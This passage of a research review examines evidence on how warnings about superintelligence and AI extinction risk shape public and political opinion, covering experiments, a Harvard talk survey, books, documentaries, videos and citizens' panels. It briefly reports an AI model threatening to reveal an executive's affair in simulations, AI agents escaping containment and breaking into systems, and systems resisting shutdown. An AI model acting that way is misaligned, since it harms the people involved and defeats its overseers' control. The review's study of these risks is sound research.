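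- an Anthropic report on simulations in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

After reading them, people lowered their rating of AI's effect on society from 2.25 to 1.85 on a five-point scale, a drop of a tenth of the scale's range. The Bayes factor of 147,324 is overwhelming evidence that answers changed, but it does not measure how large the change was or how long it lasted. Confidence that testing can make AI safe fell from 2.17 to 1.85.

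The paper's result on loss of control was inconclusive, but a change in the questions may have hidden an effect. Before the reading, participants judged mild statements, such as that AI systems can influence people's opinions. Afterwards they judged stronger ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, as one would expect with stronger statements. Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers' answers only with those readers' earlier answers, but comparing them with the answers of people who read the neutral packets is more informative.

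| Average change on a five-point scale | Doomsday packet | Language models (human terms, plain terms) | Recommendation systems (human terms, plain terms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is positive | −0.40 | +0.13, +0.13 | +0.10, +0.05 |
| Testing can make AI safe | −0.32 | +0.18, +0.27 | +0.16, +0.13 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.29, −0.41 | −0.75, −0.69 |

Agreement about loss of control fell least among the Doomsday readers. By a rough calculation, their difference from the language-model readers is borderline statistically significant, and their difference from the recommendation-system readers is clearly significant. The warnings probably left people more worried about control than a neutral text would have. But the second comparison may overstate this effect, because people who had just read about film suggestions may still have been thinking of them when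 asked about turning AI off.

The experts in Field's survey hardly changed their views after reading short warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The groups were tiny, but people new to the subject may have more room to change their views, a pattern that also appears in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

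### Definitions, analogies and pictures

People need some idea of what AI is before they can weigh a warning about superintelligence. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), from the FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies communication, describes a pilot survey in which 250 people wrote their own definition of AI and then read one of five definitions, assigned at random. All five presented AI as a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data. The institute found that two of them made people less inclined to describe AI as sentient or conscious. One of those two included an explicit statement that AI has no human-like awareness or consciousness.

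That ranking rests on about ten people per definition, because only the 21% of participants who said their understanding had changed went on to explain how. Every participant read a definition, so the survey cannot separate the effect of reading one from the effect of answering the same questions twice. A campaigner would also object that the phrase "identifying patterns in data" may discourage talk of conscious robots but gives no hint of why such a system might resist being switched off.

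The institute also tried analogies in interviews, comparing AI to things such as an amplifier, a telescope, a credit score and a rigged game. It then tested messages in three survey experiments with 7,867 adults between July 2022 and March 2023. All the messages concerned bias in AI, so the results offer little guidance on the comparisons used to warn of extinction, such as nuclear weapons or a cleverer species.

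An older experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, did mention the end of humanity. Support for AI was 55% among people who read a "Pandora's box" text, 59% among people who read one about social progress, and 58% among people who read neither. The difference between the two texts was modest, but each was only a sentence long. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference.

Few published experiments seem to test the names themselves. Campaigners argue over whether to say "superintelligence", "AGI" or "AI safety", and whether to mention how many experts are worried, mostly without randomised evidence about what works better.

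### Extinction against jobs, children and weapons

Some advocates of AI regulation think campaigners should talk about something other than superintelligence. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

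Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Respondents saw each message three or four times in total. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly and produces a clear ranking. Messages about jobs came first and messages about children were also highly effective, while messages about existential risk came last overall.

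Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is "not an effective theme for engaging the public". Their method does not fully support this, because it ranks messages against one another, and a message can come last and still be better than saying nothing. They also tested only three of the many ways to describe extinction. One badly received line about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme, and the same could have happened to any other theme. The abstract reports that existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but among people aged 18 to 24 it came fourth of six. The authors work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI and other public issues, though people worried about extinction would not obviously want this result.

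Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Worry about jobs divides the parties more than the ranking might suggest. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in early 2026 that 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans were worried about losing work or hours to AI. That 18-point gap is about as wide as the 16-point gap on extinction in the ABC poll. Another difficulty is that people in the focus groups run by Trippenbach and colleagues cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

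A campaign can combine several themes. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservatives and liberals used dials to register their reactions to messages about AI. The firm judged that one sequence worked with men and women on both sides. It began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face break-in, and ended with future catastrophe. There were only a few groups and no randomised comparison, so we don't know whether the order helped or whether the same people would have responded as well to the ending alone.

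Shifting the subject to jobs or chatbots also has a drawback for people whose main worry is superintelligence. Voters who mobilise over jobs may win retraining schemes, and parents who mobilise over chatbots may win age limits. Both would be gains, but neither would stop a company from building a system it cannot control. No experiment has tested whether these issues draw attention away from superintelligence, which is the reverse of the objection that superintelligence distracts from present harms.

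### Whether fear breeds resignation

Trippenbach and colleagues explain their ranking partly through terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of their own death defend themselves by clinging to their existing beliefs and avoiding the subject. They add that people underestimate exponential growth and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but their survey did not test them. The evidence for terror management theory is also weaker than they suggest, since Many Labs 4, a large replication project that Klein and colleagues published in 2022, failed to reproduce one of the theory's classic results.

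The two randomised studies give little sign that people rejected the message to protect themselves. In the Zurich experiments, readers of extinction headlines rated the danger higher than the control group did, and the Doomsday readers became more negative about AI. If most people had rejected the message, those averages should have stayed the same or moved the other way.

Resignation is a different reaction, in which people believe the warning but conclude that nothing will help. The Doomsday readers became less confident in safety testing, which could be the start of resignation. It could equally be what campaigners hope for, because people who doubt that tests can catch a dangerous system have a reason to want it stopped. Hou and colleagues did not ask what people thought should be done, so their results fit both interpretations.

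UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment that did ask about policy. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts of when "transformative AI" would arrive, ranging from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets. Evidently, people can worry about AI without demanding action. Similarly, voters who told The Argument's pollsters that they expected extinction ranked other issues higher. This need not be a sign of despair, since a slight increase in worry may not be enough to make someone want a new welfare programme.

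Research on other dangers suggests pairing a warning with something people can do. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 papers on frightening messages, many of them about health. They found that these messages usually moved people in the intended direction, and identified no circumstances in which they backfired. The effect was larger when the message also told people what they could do. The FrameWorks Institute likewise advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm. But a voter can't act on superintelligence as directly as a smoker can quit smoking, and can at most press other people to act. The obvious experiment would vary both whether people receive an extinction warning and whether they are given a realistic action, then count how many take the action.

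### Whether company warnings are marketing

Many of the best-known warnings about AI come from people who build it. Critics suspect that executives who say their product could end the world are also promoting its power to investors. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, presents this charge as part of the distraction argument, which holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and that the hype draws attention away from present harms.

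The analysis gives reasons to doubt each link. A simpler account is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and the resulting race made more people worry about extinction. Companies also publicly express strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands, which would be strange if they were trying to hide those harms. And OpenAI's agreements restricting what people could disclose covered every kind of harm, including those that supposedly made good publicity. These are good replies to the claim that warnings are a deliberate distraction, but they are weaker against the suspicion that companies benefit from the warnings anyway, because a warning can be both sincere and good for business.

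The Doomsday packet, which included one text from Anthropic among its three, gives some indication of how well such warnings work as advertising. Readers thought worse of AI's effect on society afterwards, and there was moderate evidence that their overall expectations about AI replacing human workers did not change. The share who expected AI to put human experts out of a job rose by about nine percentage points, but the evidence for this rise fell short of the paper's threshold. Such articles do not seem to make members of the public want more AI. The packet was not tested on investors, who might react quite differently.

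### Who delivers the warning

Many people already distrust AI companies, and the evidence extends beyond Quinnipiac's American polls. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, in which 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind and 33% thought they did.

People may find a warning more believable when it goes against the speaker's interests, as when a tobacco executive admits that cigarettes kill, so company heads are not necessarily poor messengers. An employee who gives up a salary to warn the public has even more to lose. Trust ratings don't show whether listeners think Dario Amodei is warning them about his own product or advertising it.

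A messenger experiment could give every participant the same paragraph about extinction but randomly attribute it to a university scientist, a company head, a former employee or a senator. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, compared messages rather than messengers, testing positive and negative accounts of AI's environmental impact on 2,142 Americans. The positive accounts made people more optimistic about that impact and less supportive of regulation.

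Most existing evidence on AI's public figures doesn't separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of what they said. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports a poll on statements by technology figures, including Marc Andreessen and David Sacks. Only 18% disagreed with a statement that AI would bring enormous gains by speeding up science, while Andreessen's view of AI as a moral duty was less popular. Because the statements made different claims, the poll is better evidence about which arguments for AI people like than about whom they believe. The Doomsday packet has the same limitation, because it combined a campaign group, a famous scientist and a company.

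### Whether party leaders will split opinion

Many voters have no settled view of AI, and such voters often follow elite cues, which are signals from trusted leaders about what to think. Campaigners fear that AI will become a partisan issue in the United States, as climate change did. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula argued in 2021 that Republicans became more sceptical about climate change partly in reaction to Democratic politicians talking about it. If that is right, a campaign that recruits too visibly from one party can lose the other party's voters.

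AI has not yet divided people that sharply. That puzzle was the starting point for an experiment by Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) on what 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy know and believe about AI and its economic effects. In Germany, where party was only one of several predictors of support for legal rules, Cremaschi and colleagues found that opinions were more closely tied to ideology among people who saw AI mainly as a risk than among those who saw it as an opportunity. The people campaigners most want to reach may therefore also be the most open to partisan cues.

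American liberals' concern about AI ending humanity has risen since 2023, while conservatives' concern has not. This may be an early sign of such a reaction, this time against President Trump's support for fast development. The cross-party success that Engagious reports does not contradict this, because a message can appeal to both sides until someone links it to a party.

An inexpensive experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would describe one proposal, such as a halt to superintelligence until scientists can show it is safe, and tell randomly assigned groups that Republican leaders support it, that Democratic leaders do, that both do, or nothing about who supports it. If support divided along party lines in the first two groups but held up in both parties in the third, campaigners would have a strong reason to recruit sponsors in pairs, one from each party.

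### From a paid reader to a voter

People in these experiments read under unusual conditions. Hou and colleagues' participants spent an average of 38 minutes on the task, earned the equivalent of $26 an hour and had to pass a comprehension test to be included in the results. Voters scrolling through the news do none of this, so the same articles would probably affect them less, although each voter may see a hundred similar articles in a year. The participants were also younger than the country's population, with a median age of 37, and 43% leaned Democratic while 26% leaned Republican.

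Some participants may have guessed which answer the researchers expected when they read three alarming articles and were then asked whether AI is good for society. Neither study included counterarguments to the warnings, whereas a politician who repeats them in public will face an opponent. A fairer test would pair a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with a critique such as *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), which examines the book's argument step by step.

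Most of the outcomes are opinions, which take no effort to change. Trippenbach and colleagues asked people which message would make them contact a representative, but did not observe whether anyone did. Hoes and Gilardi's earlier studies included a petition, which is closer to an act, among the outcomes, but their article focuses on the ratings needed to test for distraction.

Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Hou and colleagues report following up with their readers weeks later. Short interventions can have lasting effects. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that a brief conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the reduction persisted two months later. Their chatbot responded to each person's own reasons for the belief, which a headline cannot do. A comparable study of superintelligence would need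 one chatbot arguing that the danger is real, another arguing that it is exaggerated, and follow-up interviews long after the conversations.

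## Talks, books, films, videos and citizens' panels

People in the randomised experiments read texts that researchers had picked, in one sitting. Campaigners also make the full case through talks, books and films, and governments and companies sometimes bring citizens together to study AI for days. Organisers usually count tickets and views but seldom measure what anyone learned. An evening lecture at Harvard University is one of the few exceptions.

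### An evening at Harvard

Nate Soares spoke there on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed the argument for about 35 with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and took questions for another 13. Kestin raised objections he had collected from colleagues and from people in AI safety. One was that language models may be better able to interpret human goals than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human writing.

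Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 129 completed the first survey and 113 the second. The analysis covers the 89 people whose two surveys could be matched, about half the audience. Half of these 89 had jobs outside universities, 15% were retired and four were undergraduates. Nearly half said they already knew a great deal about the argument or were experts in it, and one had heard nothing about it before.

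For the main question, people estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" by choosing one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. They also rated their confidence in that answer and said whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk.

| Familiarity before the talk | People | Raised their estimate | Kept it | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
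|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone matched | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and most people chose the same range both times. The share who put the risk at 40% or more rose from 57% to 65%, a net gain of about seven people. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the evening's effect. The middle ranges are 20 points wide, so the median can only move in large jumps, and it moved because a few people crossed a boundary.

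Agreement that the risk should be a global priority was already at 93% and rose only to 96%, but the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. By comparison, 70% of American voters agreed with the same sentence in a 2023 poll, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. It rose most, by 0.80, among people who had known a little about the subject. Kestin and Soares point out that people who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident, and interpret this as a sign of greater clarity. But an hour with a fluent speaker may also make a hard question feel easier than it is. The survey cannot distinguish the two explanations because it measured people's concern without testing whether they could explain how the disaster would happen or what sceptics say.

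### What the Harvard survey leaves open

People answered the two surveys about an hour apart, so the week's news can't explain the change. But some people may have raised their estimates because they had just heard a courteous man argue for a high number and knew why they were being asked again. Anonymous polling reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it. Others may have thought harder the second time. Also, 40 people completed only the first survey. If some of them left because the talk had not impressed them, the results from people who completed both surveys overstate how persuasive it was.

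A comparison group would help with most of this. If too many people want to attend, the organisers can assign seats by lottery and send the same surveys to those who miss out. Another survey a month later would show whether the effect lasted.

The pattern by familiarity is the study's most interesting result, but Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. A participant whose estimate had just jumped might conclude that she had known less than she thought, and tick "a little". That would produce some of the gradient even if familiarity made no difference. The apparent reversal among experts is based on only two people.

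The audience was also far from typical. People who attend a Wednesday evening talk on a book with this title are usually interested in the subject already, which helps explain the 50% starting point. The question's wording also raised the estimates, because it told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". Someone who expects governments to step in could answer 70% and still think disaster unlikely. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study, although he and Kestin published the questions and state most of these limits themselves.

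It might also matter that Soares had a questioner but no opponent. In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate on whether AI is an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it is, against Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. About two-thirds of the audience agreed with Bengio and Tegmark before the debate, and slightly fewer did afterwards.

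More time does not necessarily bring informed people closer to agreement either. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to debate for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' stayed close to 0.1%. The participants already had considered views, which most voters do not. A long explanation may have the most effect on people hearing the argument for the first time, and the Harvard audience included few of them.

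### Early tests of news stories

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, had tried something similar with news coverage in 2022 and 2023. It recruited Americans and Dutch people online and asked them to rank the most likely causes of human extinction before and after seeing an article or video about the danger from AI. Many ranked AI higher afterwards.

This result is unsurprising, because someone who has just watched a clip about AI ending humanity can name AI as a threat without believing the clip. The samples were also small, and there was no comparison group. Later randomised studies, such as Hoes and Gilardi's, are better evidence that warnings raise concern at all.

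The Observatory's repeated question is more useful as a record of how opinion changed. The share of Americans who named AI among the top causes of extinction, before seeing any article, rose from about 7% at the end of 2022 to about 12% in April 2023. ChatGPT and a widely reported open letter calling for a pause both came out between those dates.

### A bestseller and a scenario

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025 and reached the New York Times bestseller list, though sales are a poor measure of how many people finished it. Reviewers disagreed sharply. The Guardian's review was respectful, while New Scientist's reviewer found the book readable but its argument flawed. In The Atlantic, the science writer Adam Becker argued that people who warn of doom help the industry exaggerate what its products can do. Clara Collier of the magazine Asterisk, who takes the risk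 seriously, objected that the argument depends on AI making a sudden leap in ability and that the book does too little to show this will happen. Her objection is the most damaging for outreach, because a reader new to the subject would not notice the gap.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published the fictional scenario *AI 2027* online in April 2025. It follows an invented company whose AI takes over the work of AI research, and it has two endings. In one, the United States and China keep racing, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control, though only a few people hold it. The story gives readers a concrete account of what could happen, which the abstract argument lacks, but it may also lead them to treat one invented path as a forecast.

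Critics focused on the date. In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal showed that one of the curves in the supporting model rose towards infinity within a few years, almost regardless of the starting assumptions. The authors accepted some of the criticism and have since revised their timelines. They had never all agreed that 2027 was the most likely year, but a casual reader would not learn this from the title. A campaign that teaches people to expect catastrophe by a certain year risks losing their support if the year passes without one.

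Many people learned about the scenario second-hand. A film about it by AI in Context, the video channel of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, drew several million views. No published study seems to have tested what readers or viewers took from *AI 2027*.

A work can also reach many people without making superintelligence risk its main message. In February 2026, the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer published an essay, "Something Big Is Happening", which reportedly drew more than 80 million views. He wrote that AI could now help to improve itself, which is an early step in the argument about superintelligence. But he said his core message was that workers should start using AI tools.

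### Two documentaries

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* follows its co-director Daniel Roher, who had already won an Oscar, as he prepares to become a father and asks people who fear AI and people who are eager for it whether this is a good time to have a child. He also interviews Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who run OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The film opened in 786 American cinemas on 27 March 2026. The Numbers' *The AI Doc* records takings of $646,020 in the first weekend and $1,271,825 over two weeks. At about $12 a ticket, that is a little over 100,000 people over the two weeks, and an average of 68 per cinema for the opening weekend. The film reached Netflix in September, and Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) announced that "hundreds of millions of people" could now see it.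 That number describes subscribers with access. The non-profit, whose founders appear in the film, gave no viewing figures. It hopes the film will help create "massive public pressure" on AI.

Critics mostly liked *The AI Doc*. Of 57 reviews on Rotten Tomatoes, 86% were positive, and ScreenAnarchy's *THE AI DOC* (2026) called the film a must-see. Critics' doubts were mainly about whether it explained anything. LiFO's *Το The AI Doc βγαίνει στις αίθουσες και βάζει τους ισχυρότερους ανθρώπους*, a Greek news report, relays the New York Times' verdict that the film was often interesting but confused more than it clarified. Pulliam-Moore (2026), in *The AI Doc is an overwrought hype piece for doomers and accelerationists*, a review for The Verge, complained of "too much access and not enough thought". Bui, in *Could AI Make This Documentary?*, expected AI sceptics like herself to leave with much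 the same view they came in with. She contrasted the film with *Ghost in the Machine*, a documentary from the same festival season that relies more on historians and philosophers than on technologists.

Upworthy's *'The AI Doc' documentary on Netflix is horrifying, hopeful, and beautifully human* is by someone closer to the audience campaigners want. She says she normally scrolls past technology documentaries and had been avoiding the subject of AI. After watching the film, she could explain that companies that distrust one another are racing, that speed may take priority over safety, and that nobody is sure what a superintelligence would do. She did not mention how training shapes an AI system's goals, or why a system might resist being switched off. She is only one viewer, and a professional writer, but her account suggests that people learn about the race from a film more easily than they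 learn the technical argument.

*The AI Doc*, the Center for Humane Technology's web page for viewers, offers a discussion guide and an invitation to join a campaign called the Human Movement. Besides counting views, the Center could count the people who sign up after watching, which would at least record something they did.

*Instadocs: AI Gone Wild*, a much shorter film about the Hugging Face break-in, probably got more attention in a week on Netflix than *The AI Doc* did in cinemas. Netflix released it on 12 October 2026, and TheWrap's *'Below' Stays Atop Netflix TV Top 10 With 21 Million Views* reports that it had 5.1 million views in one week, third among English-language series. Netflix counts views by dividing the hours watched by the running time, so for a 27-minute film that is about 138 million minutes of viewing, compared with perhaps 11 million for the cinema run of *The AI Doc*.

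Playtech's *REVIEW „AI Gone Wild”, documentarul de pe Netflix* praised the documentary for making a technical subject clear to people without advanced knowledge of programming or computer security. The Romanian reviewer took away the point that campaigners find hardest to get across, writing that the story is about systems that pursue the goals they have been given in ways nobody expected, not about robots becoming conscious.

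Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, the company that was attacked, appears in the film and says he spent more than two hours trying to correct its mistakes. He called it very disappointing as journalism, though fun as science fiction, according to IT之家's *为博流量渲染末日叙事，Hugging Face CEO 吐槽 Netflix《AI 失控》纪录片*, a Chinese technology report. The film includes footage of evil robots and gives the AI agents human voices. The journalist Kevin Roose compares the agents' behaviour to the birth of a cult and says they became paranoid about "poisoning". He was drawing on logs in which the agents wrote about their task, and a researcher in the film explains that such systems use the language of the human writing they learned from.

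In volny.centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence unikla z izolace, nabourala se do cizích systémů*, Steve Yaccino, who made the film, defends its voices. He says the agents disagreed with one another, used slang and exclamation marks, and expressed surprise, and that his team wanted to show this. The agents did write that way, but a tremble in an actor's or synthetic voice adds something the logs do not contain. Hou and colleagues found that human terms in an article made almost no difference to readers, but that finding may not hold for voices and robot footage.

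Delangue also objected to what the film left out. Asharq Al-Awsat's *بين الحقيقة والإثارة... وثائقي «نتفليكس» يضع الذكاء الاصطناعي تحت المجهر* (2026) reports that he wanted it to discuss how poorly the agents had been contained and monitored. He also wanted viewers to hear that a closed commercial model had hampered his team's defence, and that an open model had then helped. His company's business is hosting open models, so he has an interest in the last point. The point about containment is more important for public understanding, because viewers who learn only that clever machines broke out will draw a different lesson from those who also learn that a company had not monitored them properly.

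### What a minute of attention costs

Charities that fund this work want to know what their money achieves. *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025), named after an organisation that compares charities by results per dollar, estimates this for online video. It calculates the minutes watched by multiplying a channel's views by the length of its videos and the share of each video that people watch. It then multiplies the minutes by three weights and divides by the cost.

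The weights cover the audience, the fidelity of the message and its alignment. A person picked at random from all of humanity has an audience weight of 1, and more influential viewers have higher weights. Fidelity is how well a minute of video conveys an important idea, compared with a minute from Robert Miles, a British maker of AI safety videos. Alignment is how closely the message matches what the donor wants people to hear, on a scale from −1 to 1.

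Miles's own channel makes a good example.

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1 million | Estimate: ten years at about $100,000, based on three years of grants |
| Views multiplied by length | About 96 million minutes | YouTube's records |
| Share watched | 33% | Assumption, based on talks with video makers |
| Minutes watched | 31.6 million | Calculation |
| Audience weight | 12 | Judgement |
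| Fidelity weight | 1 | True by definition, since his videos set the standard |
| Alignment weight | 1 | Judgement |
| Weighted minutes per dollar | About 380 | Calculation |

Only the row from YouTube's records is a measurement. Without the weights, a dollar buys about 32 minutes. If people watched 25% of each video and the audience weight were 4, as it is for the channel Rational Animations, the result would fall from 380 to about 96 with the same number of views.

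Abramovitch gave Miles a high audience weight after asking about 50 people which makers of AI safety videos they knew. Nearly all named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of him. This is evidence of Miles's influence, but Abramovitch found about 46 of the 50 at Mox, a San Francisco community space, and at a local social evening. Abramovitch says he would rather attract a poor computer science student at MIT than a mid-level property developer in Miami. That preference makes sense for recruiting researchers, but the reverse may be better for building public support, since the developer also votes and is less likely to have heard the argument.

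The study reports that good channels produce 150 to 300 weighted minutes per dollar, compared with about 10 from paying people the average world income to watch and about 8 from YouTube advertising. The last two figures are unweighted, so the comparison is unfair. Miles's unweighted figure is 32 minutes per dollar, which is still a good result, but it is four times the advertising figure rather than 40 times. The averages also describe past spending, so they don't show what another $100,000 from a donor would achieve.

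Michaël Trazzi, who makes videos as The Inside View, publicly disputed his scores, saying the study had underestimated the minutes people spent on his TikTok clips by a factor of ten. His count of 4.15 million minutes and the study's cost figure of $26,000 work out to 160 minutes per dollar. The study's combined weight of 0.1 reduces that to 16. Trazzi first proposed a weight of 2, then halved it to 1 after another commenter doubted his score for fidelity. That leaves the figure at 160, ten times the result with the study's weight.

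Abramovitch also subtracts a channel's revenue from its costs, which can distort its score. The podcast Cognitive Revolution, which he estimated had cost $750,000 and earned $500,000, counts as costing $250,000. A channel that broke even would have no cost and an infinite score. Rational Animations came eighth despite having the most views, largely because it had spent about $4.4 million.

*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* makes the more basic objection that minutes watched are the wrong measure if the aim is for people to act. By Trazzi's figures, his most popular clip had 1.4 million views, about 217,000 people watched to the end, and about 11,000 then followed his account. Nobody counted how many went on to write to a politician, but the number must be much smaller, since following an account takes only one tap.

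Donors and organisers have started to rely on these calculations anyway. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* advertises a three-month programme for 20 people on the grounds that a dollar buys about 120 minutes of viewing, which it calls "attention arbitrage". The minutes may well be cheap, but a short quiz at the end of a video could begin to show whether they leave people able to explain the risk.

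### Citizens' panels and deliberative polls

Citizens' panels invite people by lottery, which partly corrects the self-selection that shapes a film's audience and spoils the Harvard survey. Organisers typically write to thousands of randomly chosen households, then choose from the volunteers a group that matches the population in age, sex, region and education. For Climate Assembly UK in 2020, the organisers sent 30,000 letters, received about 1,700 positive replies and chose just over 100 people. Those who replied probably cared more about climate change than most people, so the organisers also matched the members to the public on how worried they were about it. A panel on superintelligence would also need members whose level of worry about the subject matches the public's.

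Panel members usually receive travel costs and a payment, hear from experts with different views, and discuss what they heard in small groups with a trained moderator. A panel ends by agreeing on recommendations. In a deliberative poll, which James Fishkin of Stanford University devised, people answer the same private questionnaire before and after the discussions and need not agree on anything. Fishkin's team often surveys a similar group that never meets, which provides the comparison that Harvard lacked.

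The method can change people's minds on divisive subjects. In 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues brought 523 American voters to a hotel in Texas for a weekend on immigration, health care and other issues, and surveyed 844 others who stayed at home. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals where they had been furthest apart, which suggests that people can move away from their party's position after talking to one another. Opinion on AI is less partisan than opinion on immigration, so there may be less of a gap to close.

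Stanford has also run deliberative polls on AI, sponsored by Meta. In October 2023, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. Most accepted that chatbots could seem human, provided users knew what they were talking to. A 2024 forum asked people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey about AI agents that act on a user's behalf. In 2025 Stanford announced another forum on agents, with several companies taking part. These discussions were about product design, not whether companies should build superintelligence.

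Panels without a company sponsor have considered broader questions. During the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the campaign group Connected by Data brought together 11 people chosen by lot. They followed the public events around the summit for several days, and their recommendations included a global body to govern AI. A panel that small can show what thoughtful citizens say after a few days of listening, but it can't represent Britain's 67 million people. In 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, its government had 60 randomly chosen residents spend three weekends on what Europe should do about AI. Neither panel had to decide whether to prohibit superintelligence.

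### Who writes the briefing

Whoever commissions a citizens' panel chooses its question, and that choice can affect the panel's conclusions more than the briefing does. An AI company is unlikely to pay citizens to consider whether it should stop development. A campaign group might ask them to choose between a prohibition and a treaty, without the option of letting development continue.

Organisers of a deliberative poll normally draft a booklet of arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory group of people with opposing interests checks it before anyone else reads it. Afterwards, participants rate how balanced the materials and moderators were. Those ratings can expose crude bias but are less good at catching omissions, because people new to a subject won't notice that an argument they have never heard is missing.

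Balance is unusually hard to define when a panel's subject is superintelligence. A booklet that gives half its pages to people who expect extinction and half to people who call it fantasy would leave out the large group of researchers who think extinction is unlikely but far from impossible. Dividing the space according to expert surveys would require settling the dispute between AI Impacts and University College London about what experts believe. The order of topics also matters, because members who spend the first day on medical breakthroughs will hear the second day's warnings differently. Giving a proponent and a sceptic a veto over each other's factual claims would help, as would publishing the booklet early enough for outsiders to object before the panel meets.

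Deliberative polls also often include factual questions, which outreach on AI generally lacks, so the organisers can see whether people learned anything as well as whether they changed their minds. A panel on superintelligence could ask members, before and after deliberating, to explain why a system might resist correction and how a sceptic would reply. Members who could do both would show understanding, whichever side they ended up on.

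A panel teaches only its members unless other people hear about its work. Since 2010, Oregon has sometimes asked about 20 randomly chosen voters to study a ballot measure for several days and write a page about it. The state prints the page in the pamphlet it sends to every voter. John Gastil and his colleagues found in experiments that reading the page improved people's knowledge of the measure, even when the facts didn't favor their own side.

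## What politicians know and how they are informed

Ted Lieu (2026), a California Democrat, says in *AI is already too powerful* that he is one of only three members of Congress with a computer science degree. The other 530 or so, like most legislators elsewhere, depend on others to explain superintelligence to them, such as witnesses, aides, companies, campaigners or journalists.

### What surveys of officials have found

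In some of the earliest surveys, researchers asked elected officials from American counties, cities and townships how AI would affect the country and their own communities between 2025 and 2050. The surveys took place in 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. Most officials expected more surveillance (83%), misinformation (69%) and political polarisation (59%), while 62% thought AI would be good for American innovation. Many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Support for regulation among Republican officials grew to a majority between the two rounds. These findings are now mostly of historical interest, and local officials will not decide whether a company may build superintelligence.

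State legislators have more power over AI companies. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed them in late 2021 and early 2022 for *How New Issues Become Polarized*. Almost all (96%) supported the careful management of AI, which few people would oppose. A majority (65%) said it was better to start regulating at once than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties differed over methods, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans choosing formal government regulation.

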